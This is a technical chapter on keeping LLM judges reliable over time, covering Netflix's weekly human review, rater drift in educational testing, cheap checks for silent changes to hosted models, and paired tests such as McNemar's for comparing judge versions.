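Fresh samples, unlike anchors, can show how the judge handles kinds of items that didn't exist when the team chose the anchors. The most detailed account of a fresh sample in use comes from Netflix. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes judges for explanations, the short messages that tell viewers why the service recommends a title. The system produced hundreds of thousands of distinct explanations a week during the tests. Three judges, one for each mandatory criterion, pass or fail every explanation. If any judge fails it, the generating model gets the judge's reason and tries again. After three unsuccessful retries, the system drops the explanation.

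Each week the team draws about 300 explanations for human review. It groups explanations by the judges' decisions (served without revision, served after revision, or dropped), samples each group separately, and favours newer titles, where it expects agreement to fail first. At least three raters label each explanation, and the majority label becomes the reference. For each criterion, the team then calculates the share of explanations the raters failed that the judge also failed, the share of those they passed that the judge also passed, and how often the judge rejected an explanation for the same reason as the raters.

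Sampling by the judge's decision guarantees enough rejected items to check, but it distorts these shares unless the team weights the strata. Suppose a judge serves 8,000 explanations and drops 2,000, and that raters would fail 5% of those served and 80% of those dropped. The judge has caught 1,600 of 2,000 bad explanations, or 80%. In a sample of 150 served and 150 dropped explanations, raters would fail about 7.5 and 120, so the judge would appear to have caught 120 of 127.5, or 94%. Weighting each sampled item by the number of live items it represents brings the figure back to 80%. Kong and colleagues keep the strata the same every week so that the weeks are comparable. However, they describe no weighting and don't give the strata's sizes, so the effect on their figures is unknown.

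The weekly review also found faults that didn't show in the agreement figures. Some explanations passed every mandatory criterion and still read oddly. Others compared two stand-up specials that had the same catalogue tags but came from very different cultural settings. When such a pattern recurs, Netflix's writing experts revise the labelling guidelines. The raters follow these guidelines directly, and the team derives the judges' rubrics from them, so one revision changes both the human standard and the judge. Agreement may look steady across the revision even though a "pass" now means something else, so the figures from before and after it aren't directly comparable.

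### Can a flexible threshold hide a failing judge?

Netflix has no fixed minimum for agreement. For each measure, the team scores the judge and each rater against the majority label on the same weekly sample, and raises an alert if

judge's score < mean of the raters' scores − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores

Kong and colleagues chose this rule so that a week of difficult items, on which people also disagree, wouldn't count against the judge. The aim is reasonable because human disagreement limits how closely any judge can match the labels. But the rule can also hide a failing judge, as a hypothetical example with three raters over several weeks shows.

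| Week | Raters' scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Lowest score without an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.95, 0.93, 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| Harder items | 0.82, 0.80, 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| One rater misreads the guidelines | 0.95, 0.93, 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.49 |

If the scores are the share of bad explanations caught, a judge in the last week could miss half of them without triggering an alert. That week's items were no harder than usual, and two of the three raters had no trouble with them. The standard deviation measures how far apart the raters' overall scores are, not how often the raters disagree. In the week of harder items, all three raters disagreed with the majority more often, but to a similar extent, so the threshold fell because the mean fell.

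Chance adds to the problem, because a standard deviation calculated from three values is very imprecise. If the raters' scores were independent and normally distributed, it would lie between 0.16 and 1.9 times its true value in 95% of weeks. The allowance for the judge could then vary about twelvefold with no change in the raters. Using more raters per item would reduce this variation.

The rule also works against the judge because each rater's own vote counts towards the majority, while the judge's doesn't. Suppose that three raters and the judge each give the right verdict 80% of the time and err independently. A rater then matches the majority 84% of the time and the judge only 74%, although they are equally accurate. If the raters' scores were close together, this judge would trigger a false alert. Scoring each rater against labels from other people would remove the raters' advantage.

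During the five-week online test, the judge stayed above the threshold every week on every measure, including on new titles alone. The paper doesn't report the weekly scores or thresholds, so it's unclear how much of this result is due to a good judge and how much to a low threshold. No alert has ever triggered the planned re-tuning on the live service. A team that likes the flexible rule can make it safer by adding an absolute minimum, below which the judge fails however much the raters differ, and by checking the raters whenever their standard deviation jumps.

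### Trend scoring in educational testing

Testing organisations faced the same problem long before language models, because human raters change too. ETS, which runs the GRE and TOEFL exams, defines rater drift in *RD Connections 21* as the tendency of raters to apply inconsistent criteria over time. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes a common check, which is to mix responses that experts have already scored into the pool of live papers. If a rater's scores on those responses differ too much from the experts', the organisation may retrain or dismiss the rater, or have someone else rescore the papers.

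Trend scoring applies the idea across years. In the US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), run by the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), current raters rescore a set of responses from an earlier assessment, and the organisers compare the new scores with the old ones. The two scorings can be years apart. NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items* covers reading answers from 2012 that raters scored again in 2020. Supervisors also check about 5% of each rater's current work directly.

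NCES sets its tolerance in advance. It expects agreement across years to be within 8% of the agreement between raters in the earlier year for items with two or three score points, and within 10% for items with four to six. Kappa should also exceed 0.7 for the shorter scales and 0.6 for the longer ones, and items that fall short prompt an investigation. Like the Netflix rule, this takes human disagreement into account, but it uses the earlier year's figure, so confusion among the current raters can't loosen it. NCES reports no comparison when the test itself has changed too much, so it has no cross-year figures for the 2011 writing assessment, the first that students took on computers.

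Human raters can drift in several ways, much as judge versions can differ in severity, ranking and resolution. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, analysed scores from the 2002 Advanced Placement exam in English literature, which American secondary-school students take for university credit. As scoring went on, some raters became more or less accurate, and others began to use the scale's categories differently. Some types of drift are harder to detect than others. Wolfe, Moulder and Myford, in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, tested a statistical model on simulated ratings. It worked well for raters whose scores increasingly bunched in the middle of the scale or spread to its ends, at least when the effect was moderate or large. It had more than a 50% chance of detecting practice and fatigue effects only when those effects were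 very large.

Human raters' total drift can be small in a well-run programme. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, a scoring company's summary of research that it published in 2019, found that essay raters had become slightly harsher on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The cumulative effect on students' final scores was less than one point on scales 432 to 582 points long. Final scores combine many items, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the shifts between judge versions on single essays. Still, it provides no evidence that human raters change as abruptly as a judge can when its model is replaced.

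### A trap in choosing which items to score again

Teams like to include equal numbers of good and bad items in an anchor set, because bad ones are often rare. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025), also from ETS, shows that choosing items by their old scores can make re-scoring suggest drift when there is none.

Suppose, for example, that 900 of 1,000 papers are good and 100 are bad, and that a rater judges 90% of each kind correctly. The rater passes 820 papers and fails 180. Half of the failed papers (90) are good ones that the rater got wrong. The organisers pick 100 passed and 100 failed papers, and a second rater with the same standard and accuracy scores them again. About 50 of the failed papers will pass, because the first rater failed so many by mistake, and about 89 of the passed papers will pass again. The pass rate on these 200 papers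 rises from 50% to almost 70%, so the second rater seems much more lenient.

Donoghue and Sgammato simulated 78,750 combinations of conditions, 1,000 times each. When the old scores were balanced in this way, the usual paired t-test, which compares the old and new averages, gave far too many false alarms. It worked properly when the selected papers had the same mix of scores as the full set. NAEP uses a compromise between the two designs so that rare scores are still represented. In the simulation, the test generally gave too many false alarms with a compromise of this kind too.

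Their remedy needs a second score from the original occasion. For each old first score k, the analyst compares the average new score with the average second score that papers with the same first score received at the time. In the example, a second rater on the first occasion would also have passed about 50 of every 100 failed papers, so the comparison shows no change. The differences then combine into one statistic:

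z = sum of w_k × (new average_k − earlier second average_k) / √(sum of w_k² × SE_k²)

Here w_k is the weight of score k, based on how common it was on the first occasion, and SE_k is the standard error of the difference for that score. Average false-alarm rates for this statistic stayed at about 2% under every selection method, and it detected real shifts well. A simpler fix is to weight the items back to their original proportions. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) found that this gives agreement and t-statistics the right average, but the usual significance tests may still be wrong.

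Both papers extend the warning to automated scoring engines, and the 2025 paper includes comparisons between an engine and its improved successor. For an automated judge, the risk depends on whose verdicts the team used to choose the anchor items. If the team balanced the set by human label, it can safely compare two judge versions on it, because neither version's verdicts influenced the choice. But if people relabel the anchors, the new labels may shift in one direction even though the human standard hasn't changed. Balancing the set by the old judge's verdicts would bias a comparison between the old judge and a new one in the same way, though less if the old judge rarely changes its verdict between runs.

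ETS has also used a machine to check human raters. Trapani, Bridgeman and Breyer (2014), in *Using Automated Scoring as a Trend Score*, evaluated its essay-scoring program, e-rater, as a way to keep the GRE writing scale stable. A team could do something similar with an open-weight judge whose files and serving software it stores itself. If the gap between this frozen judge and the production judge widens on current items, the production judge may have changed, or the items may have changed in a way that affects the two judges differently. A wider gap is therefore a reason to re-score the anchors, but it can't replace them.

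### A combined design

The two audits work best together, with a few old anchors mixed into the current human labelling. The plan below suits a team whose raters can label about 110 items a week. The quantities are illustrative, and none of the studies above tested the whole combination.

The team chooses 200 recent items as anchors. It draws 100 at random, with each topic represented in proportion to its share of live items. The other 100 consist of 50 clear failures, which a random draw would mostly miss, and 50 borderline items, on which raters split or gave scores near the pass mark. A small change in the judge's severity reverses the verdicts on borderline items first. Netflix's benchmark of about 900 explanations included synthetic examples written to lie near the boundary of a criterion, because ordinary sampling rarely finds such cases. Results on the 100 items not drawn at random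 will exaggerate the effect of a change on live items, so the team should report the two halves separately. Three raters label every anchor independently, and the team stores each of their labels as well as the majority.

Every judge version scores the whole anchor set before it goes into use, and the current version scores it again each week in case the provider has changed something. The anchors should pass through the same software as live items, because a separate test script might use different settings or reach a different server, and would then be testing a different judge from the one in use.

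Each week, people label a fresh sample of 100 current items, selected based on the judge's verdict and whether the content is new. The team records each item's chance of selection so that it can weight the results. Raters must not see the judge's verdict, because it could influence their own.

**Re-labelling old anchors.** Each week, the team adds ten old anchors to the queue without marking them as old. These should come only from the random half of the set, where the original labels played no part in the selection. This avoids the problem described above. After ten weeks, the team has new labels for all 100. If 20 majority labels differ from the old ones, at least 15 must have changed in the same direction for a sign test to find a shift at the 5% level. The test checks whether changes in both directions are equally likely. At this rate, it will miss smaller changes in the human standard.

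Every six months, the team replaces the 50 oldest anchors with 50 new items. The same judge version scores the outgoing and incoming items in the same week, so any difference in agreement between them comes from the items and their labels. The other 150 anchors connect the old set to the new one. If the team replaced all 200 at once, it couldn't tell a change in the judge from a change in the anchors. When the labelling guidelines change, raters should relabel the anchors that stay in the set under the new ones, and the team should keep both sets of labels.

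A stored verdict is little use later unless the team knows what produced it. The record of each run should include the date, the model identifier that the provider returned, the service that handled the request, the full prompt and rubric, the settings (including reasoning effort), the client software version and the judge's raw output. For human labels, the team should record who gave them and which edition of the guidelines they followed.

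Together, the results narrow down the cause when agreement on current items falls, and can reveal a changed judge even when it doesn't:

| Judge's scores on anchors | New human labels on old anchors | Agreement on the fresh sample | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Same | Fell | The judge changed and now agrees less with people |
| Changed | Same | Same or rose | The judge changed without losing agreement on current items |
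| Same | Same | Fell | The current items differ from the anchors |
| Same | Changed | Fell | The raters' standard changed |
| Changed | Changed | Any result | The judge and the raters' standard both changed |

The third row is the least certain, because the judge may have changed only on a kind of item that the anchors don't include. If the earlier judge version is still available, the team can have it score the fresh sample too. If the two versions give nearly the same verdicts, the items are more likely the cause. If the verdicts differ, the judge has changed and the anchor set needs more items of that kind.

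## Detecting a model change without human labels

A team that re-scores its anchors every Monday may not find out for six days if a provider changes the judge's model on Tuesday. Cheaper checks can run every hour because they need no human labels and test only whether the model behind an interface has changed. A team can log the version information in each response, send the same small input repeatedly, compare samples of output, or track the model's probabilities for the first word of its output.

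### How much a hosted model changed in three months

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) provide the best-known evidence that such checks are worthwhile. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, they compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the first version of the paper, they asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

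But all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) and tested the models on 500 composite numbers. They found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They argued that all four snapshots were equally bad at the task and that the update had changed GPT-4's behaviour without reducing its capability. Companies don't repeat the expensive first stage of training, in which a model acquires its abilities, but regular fine-tuning can change how it responds to a particular prompt.

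The revised paper cites this criticism and adds 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy still falls, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. A model that always gave the same answer, whether "prime" or "composite", would score 50%, so the June figure supports Narayanan and Kapoor, while the March figure fits their account less well. The choice of composites may explain the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with factors below 30, but one of the revised paper's examples is 4323, which is divisible by 3.

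Their objection to the coding result was better supported. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing had fallen from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version added formatting marks around the code. The revised paper reported that, with the extra text removed, the share passing the tests rose from 52% to 70% between the two versions. The model wrote better code but no longer followed the instruction to return only code. A judge could fail in the same way if the team's software is built to read only a score and the new version adds a sentence.

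In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse. It is clearer that behaviour changed. On a survey of opinion questions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers differed between March and June, compared with 2.8% between two runs of the March version and 7.0% between two runs of the June version. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared two dated snapshots, so their results show what can happen to users of an alias within three months, but not that a pinned snapshot changed.

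### Version fields and retirement dates

The simplest check is to log the model identifier returned with each response and raise an alert when it differs from the previous one. This catches an alias that has moved to a new snapshot if the provider returns the snapshot's name. It doesn't catch a change in the serving software under the same name, and it depends on the provider labelling models honestly. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. On two benchmarks, the outputs of models that one such service sold as GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 were statistically different from those of the official models.

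Pinning a snapshot also works only until the provider withdraws it. OpenAI classes each model as active, deprecated (still working, but with its retirement announced) or shut down. The snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, 16 months after the date in its name, according to a company table quoted in *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The recommended replacement is GPT-5.5. In the same thread, a developer asks which model the alias gpt-5-mini will point to after its dated snapshot shuts down, and whether moving to the alias is safe. Moving a judge to the alias isn't safe without a new comparison, because the alias may point to a different model.

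Aliases can disappear too. On 2 June 2026, OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would remove chatgpt-image-latest on 1 December, according to its *Deprecations* page. Notice can be much shorter. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives a minimum of 60 days for publicly released models, and cloud platforms may set other dates. Requests to a retired model fail, as they did for one judge during Sunkavalli's essay audit. Anthropic has also warned that deprecated models are likely to be less reliable than active ones. A team should therefore have the old judge score every current anchor at the start of the notice period.

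### Repeated canaries

A canary is a small fixed input that a team sends repeatedly to find out whether the model behind an interface has changed. The team needs several replies from each period and a statistical test to compare them, because an unchanged model can give different replies to the same input. Checking only whether today's reply is identical to yesterday's would raise constant false alarms. Some of the variation is deliberate, since models usually pick each word at random from a set of likely ones. The rest comes from the servers, which process requests in batches. The other requests in a batch slightly affect the calculation, and successive requests may also reach different chips.

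One approach is to run a benchmark repeatedly and track the number of correct answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a project called DailyBench that tested five models this way four times a day. DailyBench stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Tracking accuracy also misses changes in individual answers that cancel out. On a medical exam in the 2023 study, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points between snapshots, but 12.2% of its answers changed.

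### Comparing output distributions

A more general test uses the full text of the replies and needs no correct answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares a sample of replies from a reference model with a sample from the interface under test. The reference can be a model with published weights or the same interface at an earlier date. A team with a commercial judge would need replies from an earlier date, so it would have to save a sample when it validates the judge.

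In their main set-up, each model continues 25 short passages from Wikipedia in up to 50 tokens (words or parts of words), about ten times per passage. The test then measures how similar two replies to the same prompt are by counting the positions at which they have the same token. From these counts it calculates

distance = average similarity within the old sample + average similarity within the new sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples

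This is an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. Suppose each reply is one of two words, and the old model replies "pass" 80% of the time and the new one 50%. Two old replies match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two new replies match with probability 0.50, as do an old and a new reply. The distance is 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. If the new model had kept the old rate, all three probabilities would be 0.68 and the distance would be zero.

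Even two samples from the same model will differ a little. To allow for this, the team can use a permutation test, which pools all the replies, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the distance each time. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a distance at least as large as the original one. The test needs no further replies from the old model, which may no longer exist.

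At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save money, and watermarking, which leaves a detectable pattern in the text. It was much less likely to detect a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit precision. It detected fine-tuning on code more than half the time after 42 training steps, although the test prompts were encyclopedia text.

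Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider) for four Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave outputs that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers tested, and all of that company's endpoints passed. The paper discloses this and adds that the company didn't see the results before publication. Passing doesn't certify that a provider serves the right model, because the test covers only the samples evaluated, as *Real Money, Fake Models* cautions.

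### Tracking log probabilities

Before a language model produces a token, it calculates a probability for every token it could produce. Some interfaces return the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities, known as logprobs. A single reply then contains up to 20 precise numbers as well as a word, so a test needs far less text. Chauvin and colleagues use them as follows:

1. Send the single letter "x" and request one token of output with its logprobs. Repeat this ten times in each of the two periods.
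2. List every token that appears in any of the 20 responses. If a response lacks one of them, fill in the lowest logprob in that response, since the true value can't be higher.
3. Average each token's logprob within each period.
4. Calculate S, the mean absolute difference between the two averages over all listed tokens.
5. Shuffle the 20 responses between the periods many times and recalculate S. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which S is at least as large as the real value.

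For example, if three tokens average −0.20, −2.10 and −3.50 in the first period and −0.26, −1.95 and −3.29 in the second, S is (0.06 + 0.15 + 0.21) / 3 = 0.14. The shuffling tests whether that is large compared with the logprobs' normal fluctuation. A one-letter prompt is enough because fine-tuning or quantization typically alters all of a model's weights, and so affects its response to unrelated inputs. Prompts of up to 33 tokens improved detection by only about one percentage point.

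To compare methods, the researchers made 290 slightly altered versions of five small open-weight models by fine-tuning, removing weights or adding random noise. The detection score in the table is the AUC, the probability that a method's statistic is higher for an altered model than for an unaltered one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Each method used ten replies per prompt from each model.

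| | Algebra questions | Model Equality Testing | Logprob tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 100 | 25 | 1 |
| Tokens per reply | 5 | 50 | 1 |
| Detection score | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 95% interval | 0.80 to 0.94 | 0.61 to 0.73 | 0.86 to 0.96 |
| Cost per year | $332 | $146 | $0.14 |

Logprob tracking costs about a thousandth as much as Model Equality Testing and detects small changes much better. Its main advantage over the algebra questions is price, since the two methods' intervals overlap. The researchers designed the comparison themselves and filled it with small changes, which favors a sensitive method. The costs assume that each prompt is sent hourly at GPT-4.1's prices, so collecting ten replies from each of the two periods takes 20 hours. A team that wants an answer sooner has to send more requests, but even at 20 times the price it would pay under $3 a year.

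Chauvin and colleagues also tracked 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. At a significance level of 5%, hourly tests would produce roughly 440 false alarms a year on an endpoint that never changed. The team used a much stricter rule. They compared each 24-hour period with the one before and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that token probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7.

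This rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them on open-weight models. It flagged none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but a rule this strict would miss small changes. Nobody has confirmed any of the 37. Of the providers the researchers contacted, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

The method works only where providers return logprobs. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 23% of the reachable endpoints did. Access can also end without warning. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models called through OpenRouter, which blocked one-token requests. A provider could also recognise the canary and answer it from a stored response, though discovery would damage its reputation. If a judge doesn't return logprobs, the team can use Model Equality Testing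 or have the judge score a few fixed items repeatedly.

### From a changed model to lost agreement

An alarm shows that a model's outputs have changed, but the change may not affect any verdict. For example, moving the model to new hardware might shift its probabilities slightly while every item still gets the same score. On one endpoint that Chauvin and colleagues tracked, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text. Their method can't distinguish infrastructure changes from model updates.

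The size of a change in output is only a rough guide to lost quality. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between two models explained about 39% of the variation in their difference in accuracy on coding tasks (R² = 0.392). Some pairs were far apart even though both models failed nearly every task, because one wrote faulty code and the other wrote nonsense. These results also concern accuracy on code rather than agreement with human raters, and neither paper tested how well its statistic predicts a change in a judge's agreement with them.

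Agreement can also fall without triggering an alarm. If a colleague rewrites the rubric, or if the judged items or the raters' standard change, the model still responds to the letter "x" as before. A canary can also miss a change in the serving software if its settings differ from the judge's. The pinned model in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* stopped using its thinking mode at the "low" reasoning setting, and a canary sent at another setting might not have shown this. A second canary can cover part of this gap by sending a few fixed items through the judge's own software, with the production prompt and settings, and comparing the scores over repeated runs. This can catch an edited rubric, but a few items won't reveal every change in the judge's verdicts.

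### Predicting which items a new version gets wrong

Labelling would be cheaper if some signal from the models themselves could identify the items on which an update had made performance worse. Sheng and Lu looked for such a signal in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, an August 2026 preprint. They studied five updates within families of open-weight models, and the larger step from Llama 2 to Llama 3, on six benchmarks of multiple-choice questions, mathematics and coding. For each update, they tried to predict which items the old version had answered correctly and the new one got wrong. Some signals measured one model's confidence, while others measured how much the two versions' probabilities or internal states differed on the same item.

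No signal was best across all tasks and updates. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, while comparisons of the two versions' probabilities helped more often on code and harder mathematics. Confidence was much less useful without labels. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, it had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85 among items that the old model had answered correctly. A team without labels can't identify those items, and over all items the AUC was only 0.59 to 0.63. Some comparisons of the two versions declined less, though not for every task and update. One measures how much more probable the new model's answer is under the new model than under the old one. For the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, its AUC fell only from 0.80 to 0.76 on HumanEval, a small coding benchmark.

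Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of items back to the old model. Of the three cases they discuss, only one gave a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points. They tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and graded answers to tasks rather than judges' verdicts, so their results apply to judges only indirectly. Computing most of their signals also requires internal data that commercial interfaces don't provide. Still, because the best signal varied with the task and the update, a team has little reason to re-score or relabel only the items that one signal flags.

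### When to re-score the anchors

An auditor can use these checks to decide when to re-score the anchors. At the prices in *Who Drifted*, scoring 200 anchors every hour would cost about $2,700 a year, compared with about $16 for weekly scoring. A team can therefore run a canary hourly, re-score the anchors weekly, and re-score them again whenever the canary raises an alarm, the returned identifier changes or the provider announces a retirement. The weekly runs have to continue even without alarms, because a canary can miss changes that affect verdicts.

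If the anchor scores stay the same after an alarm, the team records the date and collects new canary responses as the baseline. If the scores change, the team can use the alarm date to help separate the old version's live verdicts from the new version's.

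## Testing the difference between two versions

When a new judge version scores the anchors differently from the old one, part of the difference may be due to chance. A statistical test compares the difference with what chance alone would produce. The right test depends on whether the judge gives verdicts or graded scores, and on whether the team wants to detect a change in the judge or a change in its agreement with people.

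### Why both versions should score the same items

Some items are easier to pass than others. If two versions score different samples, one may have a higher pass rate only because its sample was easier. If they score the same items, the difficulty affects both versions and mostly cancels out. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, expresses this with a standard formula for the variance of a difference:

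variance of (new − old) = variance of new + variance of old − 2 × covariance

The covariance is large when both versions tend to pass the same items. In the 200-item example, version A passes 50% of items and version B passes 37%. With a separate sample of 200 items for each version, the standard error of this 13-point difference would be about 4.9 points. Using the same 200 items for both reduces it to about 2.4 points if A passes every item that B passes. Separate samples would need about 850 items each to be as precise.

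### McNemar's test for pass-or-fail verdicts

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the items whose verdict changed. Let b be the number that went from pass to fail and c the number that went from fail to pass. The null hypothesis is that the pass rate has not changed, in which case a changed item is equally likely to have moved in either direction. The changes then behave like tosses of a fair coin:

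p = 2 × probability of at least max(b, c) heads in b + c tosses

If b and c are equal, p is 1. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use a one-sided version without the factor of 2, because they look only for losses of accuracy in compressed or sped-up models. A judge can become too lenient or too strict, so monitoring it calls for the two-sided version.

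The exact McNemar test tends to give p-values that are too large when few items change between versions. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend the "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. If nine items change in one direction and two in the other, the exact p-value is 0.065 and the mid-p value is 0.039.

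For version B, suppose that 26 of A's passes became fails and that no fails became passes:

| | Both pass | Pass to fail | Fail to pass | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans passed | 72 | 13 | 0 | 15 |
| Humans failed | 2 | 13 | 0 | 85 |

When the test is applied to verdicts, the split is 26 to 0 and p is 2 × (1/2)²⁶, or about 3 in 100 million, so the judge has clearly become stricter.

The team can also apply the test to correctness, counting how many verdicts went from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. Of the changed verdicts, the 13 on items that humans passed are now wrong and the 13 on items that humans failed are now right, so p is 1 and the test finds no difference. Both results are correct, because the pass rate fell while agreement stayed at 85%. The correctness test measures only the change in agreement, so a larger sample would not make it detect B's strictness.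 Testing the verdicts separately on human-passed and human-failed items does detect it, with a split of 13 to 0 and a p-value of about 0.0002 in each group.

This kind of cancellation is common in comparisons of similar models. In the single-author preprint *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 of them, but in 128 of those 145 they got different items right.

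Before running any test, the team has to decide how to handle replies that its software can't read. Yang and colleagues included only items on which both judges gave a readable verdict, which keeps the pairs complete. But if a new version tends to return unreadable replies on difficult items, leaving them out could make it look better than it is. The team should therefore report the number of unreadable replies from each version with the result. The software that reads the replies can affect the score more than the model does. In a small test by Singh, changing only the filter that extracts a final answer raised one model's accuracy from 23% to 57%, even though the model's output was identical.

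### Tests for average scores

For graded scores, the team calculates the difference d = new score − old score on each item. The paired t-test compares the average difference with its standard error:

t = mean of d / (standard deviation of d / √n)

The null hypothesis is that the average difference is zero. With 20 or more items, a t statistic beyond about ±2 is significant at the 5% level. The test works well for checking whether one version scores more harshly than the other, and it needs no human labels.

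A sign-flip permutation test avoids the t-test's assumption that the average difference is roughly normally distributed, so it is useful for small samples or coarse scales. Its null hypothesis is that the two versions are interchangeable, so that each difference could equally well have had the opposite sign. The procedure is:

1. Calculate the average difference.
2. Give each item's difference a random sign, keeping its size, and recalculate the average.
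3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take as the p-value the share of these averages that lie at least as far from zero as the real one.

Suppose the new version scores all six essays in a test lower than the old version did. The six differences have 64 possible patterns of signs, and only two of them (all lower or all higher) give an average difference this far from zero, so p is 2/64, or about 0.03. With five essays, the smallest possible p-value would be about 0.06.

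Teams sometimes convert graded scores to pass or fail so they can use McNemar's test. This discards information, and Kübler and colleagues found that a permutation test on the original scores was more effective.

### An interval for the change in kappa

A paired bootstrap gives an interval for the change in kappa. Neither a t-test nor McNemar's test applies directly, because kappa isn't an average of item-by-item values. The team draws 200 items at random from its 200, with replacement, so some items appear several times and others not at all. Each drawn item keeps its human label and both versions' verdicts. The team calculates both kappas on the drawn items and subtracts the old from the new. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the differences form a 95% interval.

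Kappa is 0.70 for both versions A and B, and the interval for the difference runs from about −0.10 to +0.10. An interval that excludes zero is evidence that kappa has changed. This one includes zero, but it does not rule out a substantial rise or fall.

Related items should be resampled together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because the paraphrases of one question aren't independent. If an anchor set contains several replies from the same conversation, the team should likewise resample whole conversations. Treating the replies as independent would usually make the interval too narrow.

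### How many items a paired test needs

For McNemar's test on correctness, the number of items depends on the change in agreement that the team wants to detect and on the share of items that change between right and wrong:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × share of items that change / (change in agreement)²

This formula assumes a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, like the earlier one for independent samples. To detect a 5-point fall when the judge's correctness changes on 10% of items, the team needs 7.84 × 0.10 / 0.0025, or about 310 items. Independent samples would need about 900 items each. The formula is approximate, and the exact form of the test needs slightly more items.

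| Fall in agreement | 10% of items change | 20% change | 30% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2,000 | 3,900 | 5,900 |
| 5 points | 310 | 630 | 940 |
| 10 points | 80 | 160 | 240 |

The required number of items rises with the share whose correctness changes between versions, because changes in opposite directions add noise. If two versions with 85% and 80% agreement made unrelated errors, about 29% of items would change correctness. Pairing would then not improve precision, though the team would still need to label only one set of items instead of two.

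The number of changed items needed depends on what share of the changes go in the same direction. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of ways to reduce bias in automated judges, gives a requirement of roughly 40 to 50 changed items for its 400 paired verdicts. By the formula, that holds if about 70% of the changes go in one direction. Version B's 26 changes were more than enough because all went the same way.

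For pass-or-fail verdicts, the team can avoid most of the human labelling, which is the expensive part. If both versions give an item the same verdict, they are either both right or both wrong, so the item can't affect the difference in agreement. The team could run both versions on 310 unlabelled items and have people label only the 31 or so on which the versions disagree. That would measure the change in agreement but not the level of agreement, which still requires a random labelled sample.

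Evaluators can also choose items whose verdicts are likely to change. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on a benchmark of 12,032 questions and removed those it always got right or always got wrong. This almost halved the benchmark but kept 89% of the questions whose results changed in a later comparison with an altered version of the model. Borderline anchors are also items whose verdicts are likely to change.

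For average scores, the corresponding formula is

n = 7.84 × (standard deviation of d / shift to be detected)²

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli tested such a monitor on the ENEM essays. Each version's score for an essay was the average of three runs, and a paired t-test compared the versions on random sets of essays. The standard deviation of the score differences was between 47 and 104 points, depending on the pair of versions. With 20 essays, the test had a power of at least 0.86 for four of the five version shifts. The smallest shift needed about 100 essays, which gave a power of 0.99. When both sets of scores came from the same version, the test raised a false alarm 4% to 6% of the time, close to the intended 5%.

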